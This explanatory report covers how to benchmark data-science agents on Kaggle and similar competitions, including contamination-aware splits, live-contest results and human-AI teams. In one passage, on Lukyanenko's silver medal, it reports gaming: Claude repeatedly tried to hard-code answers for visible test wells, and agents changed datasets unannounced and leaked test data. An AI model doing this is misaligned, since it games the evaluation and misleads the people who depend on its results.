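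Suppose a designer wants to test an agent whose model has a training cutoff of December 31, 2024. In the following split, the development part contains older competitions, the comparison part contains later competitions that the model may have seen, and the test part contains competitions that began after the cutoff. The years show when competitions ended in the first two parts and when they began in the test part.

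| Part | Competition | Year | Data | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Dogs vs. Cats Redux | 2017 | Images | Pretrained networks were already available |
| Development | Denoising Dirty Documents | 2015 | Images | Only 29 test images in MLE-bench |
| Development | Spooky Author Identification | 2017 | Text | Predates BERT |
| Development | Text normalisation, Russian | 2017 | Text | Strong agents can still improve on bronze |
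| Development | BNP Paribas Cardif | 2016 | Table | AutoGluon alone beats about 99% of entrants |
| Development | Porto Seguro Safe Driver | 2017 | Table | Simple baselines fall well short of a medal |
| Comparison | TGS Salt Identification | 2018 | Images | – |
| Comparison | APTOS Blindness Detection | 2019 | Images | – |
| Comparison | Google QUEST | 2020 | Text | Follows BERT |
| Comparison | U.S. Patent Phrase Matching | 2022 | Text | – |
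| Comparison | Ventilator Pressure | 2021 | Time series | – |
| Comparison | Energy Behavior of Prosumers | 2024 | Time series | Test data arrives day by day |
| Test | CSIRO Biomass | 2025 | Images | – |
| Test | RSNA Aneurysm Detection | 2025 | Medical images | Code competition |
| Test | Image Matching 2025 | 2025 | Images | Has earlier editions |
| Test | Jigsaw Community Rules | 2025 | Text | Test includes rules absent from the training data |
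| Test | March Mania 2025 | 2025 | Table | Has earlier editions |
| Test | Mitsui Commodity Prediction | 2025 | Time series | Code competition |
| Test | PhysioNet ECG Digitization | 2025 | Images of heart traces | – |
| Test | Ariel Data Challenge 2025 | 2025 | Scientific signals | Has an earlier edition |

The development part leaves out Random Acts of Pizza, which has a column that reveals the answer, and Detecting Insults (2012), whose medal thresholds probably belong to a different test set. The designer can use BNP Paribas to check whether the agent's software works, but a good score there is not evidence of skill. BNP Paribas and Porto Seguro are not in MLE-bench, so the designer would have to submit the agent's predictions for them to Kaggle.

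Every part contains images, text and either tables or time series, which prevents simple mismatches such as comparing old tables with new images, but the parts still differ in difficulty. Before the agent is run, at least two engineers should estimate the working time for each of the 20 tasks without seeing any agent's scores, and the designer should run the same kinds of simple baseline on every task.

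#### What to report for each part

The designer should publish the raw scores on the development tasks beside the baselines, but exclude these scores from the headline result. The designer should also state how often the developers ran the agent on each task while adjusting it. If the developers also trained the model on these or other Kaggle tasks, the designer should list those tasks.

For the comparison tasks, the main figures are the medal rate and the average share of entrants beaten, each with its standard error. The report should also list each task's end date, estimated working time and any major tools that appeared after it closed. A high score on these tasks shows that the agent can solve modern problems using whatever it already knows about them.

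The headline result should come from the test tasks. The report should give the same two figures for them, along with the raw score on every task, since eight tasks are few enough to inspect one by one. It should also give the model's training cutoff and each competition's start date, and identify the tasks that have earlier editions. Recalculating the result without those tasks would show how much the agent might have gained from knowing the series, although only five tasks would remain.

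The disclosures that Chan and colleagues ask of developers apply to all three parts. They cover the model, scaffold, hardware, running time and internet access, as well as any full or partial Kaggle solutions in the agent's instructions. The guidelines in their code repository also call for a separate mean and standard error for each complexity level, and a designer can report the same figures for each part of this split.

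Suppose the agent wins medals on four of the six comparison tasks (67%) and four of the eight test tasks (50%). The standard error of the 17-point difference is about 26 points, so the designer cannot conclude that the drop is real, let alone that it measures contamination. The designer can still report how well the agent did on eight competitions that began after its model's cutoff.

The split also has to be redone when the developers switch to a model with a later cutoff. If the new cutoff is the end of September 2025, only CSIRO Biomass and PhysioNet ECG Digitization still qualify as test tasks, because the other six had begun by then. Those six move to the comparison part, and the designer has to find replacements or enter the agent in competitions that are still open.

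## Testing agents in competitions that are still open

A benchmark designer can test an agent by entering it in a competition that is still open. Nobody has published the winning solution yet, so the language model cannot have read it in training and the agent cannot find it on the web. Using competitions that closed after the model's training cutoff gives only the first protection, because their solutions may already be online.

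Testing in an open competition also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the other entrants can use the same libraries and pretrained models as the agent. Kaggle scores everyone on the same hidden test set, so nobody has to reconstruct one. The agent's developers don't have the test labels either, which rules out the kind of help that Disarray had on MLE-bench.

Other differences remain, and any of them can change the agent's rank.

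| What remains | Why it matters | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | An agent with many GPUs can run more experiments than most entrants | Hardware and running time |
| Human help | A person may suggest ideas, restart the agent or choose the final submission | Every instruction from a person |
| Public notebooks | Entrants share working code during the contest, and the agent can start from it | The notebooks the agent read, and the best one's score |
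| Rivals who use AI | The rank does not compare the agent with unaided people | The contest's dates and its rules on AI |

Solutions to earlier editions of a contest also stay online, so a live contest in a long-running series is not entirely new.

### CoMind's eight competitions

In 2025 Li and colleagues entered their agent CoMind in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running. They say the eight cover diverse domains, including tables, text, images and video, but give no other rule for choosing them, so readers can't tell whether the researchers fixed the list before they saw any results. CoMind used the o4-mini model and had up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and one GPU.

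The last column of the table applies Kaggle's medal rule to CoMind's ranks. These medals are hypothetical because the contests had not ended and some, such as those in the Playground series, award no medals.

| Competition | Rank | Teams | Top % | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |
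| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| Ariel 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |

On average, CoMind ranked above 92.6% of the field. It reached medal level in all eight live contests but won medals on only 36% of MLE-bench's tasks. If its true medal rate in the live contests had also been 36%, the chance of reaching medal level in all eight would have been about 1 in 3,500. Even at the 59% rate it achieved on MLE-bench's Low tasks, the chance would have been only about 1.5%. The live contests were almost certainly easier for CoMind than the benchmark, so its live ranks can't confirm the benchmark score.

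One likely reason is that the ranks were recorded while other teams were still working, and early fields are often weak. In Porto Seguro, for example, AutoGluon's result would have ranked far higher on the first day than at the deadline. MABe Behavior had only 51 teams when CoMind was third, and teams that joined later could have pushed CoMind down. A rank in a running contest also comes from the public leaderboard, not the private one.

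#### How much came from public notebooks

CoMind builds on other entrants' notebooks and discussions, as human entrants do, so the best public notebook is the right baseline. CoMind beat that notebook in five of the eight contests. In the other three, an entrant who copied the notebook would have done at least as well.

Impostor Hunt, in which entrants had to find the fake text in each pair, was one of the three. CoMind ranked 26th of 1,037 teams without improving on the best notebook, so a copy of that notebook would also have finished in the top 2.5%. Li and colleagues give two reasons why the agent did no better. First, many of the notebooks with the most votes only combined or reused the output of better ones, so votes were a poor guide to useful ideas. Second, the dataset was so small that CoMind tested its solutions on just ten examples. A solution that is right 90% of the time has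 a 35% chance of getting all ten right, so the agent could not tell a good solution from a slightly better one. Its score on those examples reached 100% within seven hours, after which it had nothing to guide its search.

In a separate experiment on 20 MLE-bench Lite tasks, CoMind produced far fewer valid submissions without any public material, and its other results also fell sharply. The researchers did not run this comparison in the live contests, so it is unclear how much of each rank there came from the agent's own work.

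It is also unclear how much people helped the agent. Li and colleagues say they submitted CoMind's prediction files directly to Kaggle. But RSNA Aneurysm is a code competition, where entrants submit code instead of prediction files, so someone may have had to adapt the agent's code.

### DrivenData's tests on existing leaderboards

DrivenData, which hosts data-science competitions mostly on social problems, tested two coding agents on three of its own contests (Clark, *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*). The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2 Codex.

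None of the three contests was a live test like CoMind's. Conser-vision (identifying animals in wildlife photographs) and Flu Shot Learning (predicting from a table who got vaccinated) are practice contests. Goodnight Moon, in which entrants scored recordings of young children's reading exercises, was a DrivenData prize contest that had already ended. The agents could therefore have seen earlier solutions, at least for the practice contests.

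Each agent had 24 hours, a single mid-level consumer GPU, the contest's data and documentation, and the simple example solution that DrivenData gives all entrants. The staff restarted agents that stopped, usually by typing "Continue", but gave no advice on data science. They also included a target score in the prompt because the agents otherwise stopped after a few attempts, and an impossible target worked as well as a realistic one.

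Clark doesn't mention a limit on submissions, and Codex produced 62 for Goodnight Moon. DrivenData could therefore report the ranks of both the submission the agent chose as final and its best submission.

It also reported "progress to first", the share of the score gap between the organiser's example solution (0%) and the winner (100%) that an agent closed.

| Contest | Agent | Final rank | Best rank | Final progress | Best progress |
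|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conser-vision (573 entrants) | Claude | 51 | 20 | 45% | 60% |
| Conser-vision | Codex | 20 | 11 | 62% | 75% |
| Flu Shot Learning (2,277) | Claude | 251 | 251 | 93% | 93% |
| Flu Shot Learning | Codex | 297 | 297 | 92% | 92% |
| Goodnight Moon (37) | Claude | 33 | 19 | −25% | 42% |
| Goodnight Moon | Codex | 19 | 12 | 46% | 52% |

An agent's rank can give a very different impression from its progress towards the winning score. In Conser-vision, Codex finished 20th of 573 but covered only 62% of the distance to the winning score. In Flu Shot Learning, Claude covered 93% of that distance, yet 250 entrants did better because the top scores were so close together. An organiser who wants the most accurate model would care more about Codex's remaining gap in Conser-vision, but medal rates reflect only rank.

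#### The best submission and the final one

In four of the six runs, the agent discarded a better submission than the one it chose. The worst case was Claude in Goodnight Moon. Its final submission scored below the example solution it had started with, although an earlier submission would have ranked 19th.

Clark blames overfitting. The agents chose the version that looked best on their training data, and that version often did worse on the test. In Conser-vision, Claude planned to check its models on five splits of the data but used only one. The agents were reluctant to start training runs longer than about 15 minutes, which may explain why Claude used only one split.

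The final rank is the fairer measure, because entrants in a real contest must also choose among their submissions without seeing the final scores. The best rank is too generous, because finding it requires looking at the test results. If all 62 of Codex's submissions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the best would still score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Real submissions are not equally good, so some of the gap is due to the agents choosing badly.

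Codex also did better with more time. When DrivenData got it to work on Goodnight Moon for nine days, its best rank rose from 12th to seventh and its best progress from 52% to 66%. Human entrants have weeks or months, so a 24-hour limit can understate what an agent can do in a live contest. Results also varied between runs. Clark reports that a single session could produce a submission in the top 2% or only in the top 50%.

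### Competing against people who use AI

By 2026, strong human entrants in live contests often directed several agents. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how one of the company's employees won the March 2026 Playground contest, which involved predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. Three language models wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and the winning solution combined 150 of the resulting models. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that made this possible, so it has a reason to stress speed and computing power. The employee guided the work throughout, so the win doesn't show how well an agent would do alone.

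People and agents divided the work in the same way in a longer competition, which Lukyanenko describes in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*. Entrants had three months to predict the geology around oil wells, and Lukyanenko's team won silver by finishing 93rd of more than 6,000. Agents wrote almost all the code, while Lukyanenko decided what to try. Claude repeatedly tried to hard-code answers for the three test wells that entrants could see, although Kaggle replaces them with hidden ones for scoring. Agents also changed datasets without notice and let information leak from the test data. Without supervision, an agent might have submitted such work.

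Yao notes that Kaggle does not prohibit AI assistance in either upload or code competitions. Under ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, which govern a series of University of Wisconsin contests on Kaggle, coding agents are "allowed and expected", although individual contests may restrict entrants to models with public weights. However, Clark points out that contest rules often forbid entrants from sending sensitive data to outside companies, which excludes the strongest commercial models.

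Rank still seems to reflect lasting differences between entrants. Yao found that recent medals kept most of their power to predict a person's next result after ChatGPT appeared. From 2023 on, medals less than a year old had 95% of the predictive power of a person's whole medal record, compared with 99% before. If AI had made all entrants equally good, recent medals should have lost this power. But medals may now partly reflect skill at directing AI, and Yao stresses that nobody can observe these entrants without access to AI.

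CoMind ranked above 92.6% of "human competitors" on average, but some of those people had similar tools. This makes a high rank more impressive, but it also means the rank doesn't show how an agent compares with people working without them. As more entrants submit whatever their agents produce, the middle of the leaderboard may come to reflect the typical agent.

#### New tasks and a ten-day contest

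*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who were free to use AI. The researchers created 17 tasks in six industries, including insurance and healthcare, and opened them to the public for ten days in October 2025. Twenty-nine teams made valid submissions. The researchers generated the data themselves and hid some of the useful information in images, text and other files, so that a standard model trained on the main table would do poorly. Because they know how the data was generated, they can also calculate the best possible score, which is a firmer basis than the best human entry for measuring how much room for improvement remains.

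After the contest closed, Luo and colleagues ran several AI systems without human help and worked out where each would have ranked. MorphMind, an agent, did best and would have placed 9th. Claude Code would have placed 10th. GPT-5.5, which wrote one program per task without testing it, would have placed 11th. They conclude that human expertise is still essential.

The comparison gives only weak support for this. The agents had ten minutes per task, and the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. The scoring, on the other hand, favoured the AI systems. For a team ranked *r* among the *n* teams that attempted a task, the score is

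q = (n + 1 − r) / n,

and a team that skips a task gets 0. If every team had attempted every task, the average overall score would have been about 0.52. The median was 0.156, so many teams must have skipped most of the tasks. An AI system could rank above them simply by attempting all 17.

### The argument from Kaggle's staff

Sculley and colleagues argue that researchers should treat competitions as the gold standard for testing generative AI. They consider leakage, such as test answers entering a model's training data, the most important and difficult problem in evaluating these models. In a live competition with new tasks, all the teams work during the same period, before anyone can publish the answers. Organisers have also learned to guard against cheating, for example by hiding test labels and running entrants' code on their own machines.

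They worked at Kaggle, which gains visitors and influence if researchers take this advice. Kaggle's parent company, Google, also makes some of the models under test. Kaggle has since expanded its role in evaluation. In January 2026, *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) announced a service that lets anyone design and run tests of AI models on the site. Ishihara's slides, *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望 / kaggle-in-the-agentic-era* (2026), quote Risdal, a product lead at Kaggle, calling for "competitions, but for models and agents".

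Despite this interest, the argument about leakage is sound for any organiser who can keep new tasks secret, and the AgentDS contest shows that a university team can do this without Kaggle. But preventing leakage is not enough to make a contest a gold standard. CoMind entered contests whose winning solutions did not yet exist, and its ranks are still hard to interpret because of the public notebooks, early snapshots and unknown selection.

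The supply of suitable contests may also change. Ishihara expects companies to stop bringing Kaggle the problems they can set up themselves, and expects simulation contests, in which entrants' programs usually play against each other, to become standard. These contests have no file of correct answers for a model to memorise, but they test a different skill from training a model on labelled data.

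### Objections to live tests

A live result cannot be repeated under the same conditions, because after the deadline winners publish their methods and the entrants are no longer competing. Developers can still rerun the agent to see how much its scores vary. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports such reruns for a system called Ultra-CC, which scored 535.4 in a single live run at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. Later runs with the system's general method, without its special preparations for the contest, averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

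The repeats show that the gold medal was not luck, since even the lowest score was far above the threshold. Beating the best human was less certain, because the lowest score was about three points below the best human's. On Kaggle, a developer could also repeat an agent's run and score it through late submissions, where the site accepts them. The reruns would have to use the same model and only the notebooks available at the time of the original run.

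Open competitions are also slow. Lukyanenko's contest lasted three months, and a developer who wants to compare two versions of an agent can't wait that long for each result. Entering near the deadline shortens the wait but gives the agent access to more public notebooks. Entering early limits that access but lengthens the wait, because the agent's rank means little until the other teams have finished.

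Each contest also gives an agent only one rank, and the field of competitors changes between contests. Eight contests are a small sample. Even if an agent reaches medal level in all eight, its true medal rate could be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that the eight are a random sample of the contests of interest, and nobody can assume that about CoMind's eight contests.

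Finally, live contests close, so a live test needs a steady supply of new ones and someone to keep entering them. RSNA Aneurysm and Ariel 2025 were both open when CoMind entered them. About a year later, Jin and colleagues used both as test tasks in MLE-InsightBench, and by then the gold-medal teams had published their solutions. Kaggle's staff see the same problem with benchmarks in general, and warned in a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer that leaderboards often stop tracking current models once the researchers move on to another project.

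### What a live result adds to an offline score

Developers can run many agents on the same tasks as often as they like with an offline benchmark such as MLE-bench, so it is better than a live contest for comparing agents or versions of the same agent. A live contest is better for checking whether an offline score depends on old solutions, past competitors or reconstructed test sets. This check is useful only if developers run the same agent on both, with the same model, time limit and hardware.

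To make the live part convincing, the developers should publish their rule for choosing competitions before the agent enters any. The rule could be to enter the next ten Kaggle competitions that award medals and allow the agent's model. They should also fix the day the agent enters, for example two weeks before each deadline, and let it choose its own final submissions. Afterwards, they should report its final rank on the private leaderboard for every competition and list any in which it failed to submit a valid file.

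Developers should report each result beside that of the best public notebook available when the agent entered. If the agent finishes 40th and the notebook would have finished 45th, the agent has added little. To estimate the agent's own contribution more directly, developers could run it again without access to notebooks and submit that run after the deadline.

Suppose an agent has a medal rate of 75% on MLE-bench and reaches medal level in seven of ten live contests. Its offline score is then less likely to depend mainly on remembered solutions, although in the live contests it may have taken ideas from notebooks that other competitors shared. If it reaches medal level in only two of ten, the possible explanations include contamination, stronger rivals and unfamiliar formats. To find out which applies, the developers would have to read the agent's logs and rerun it on finished contests with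 similar formats.
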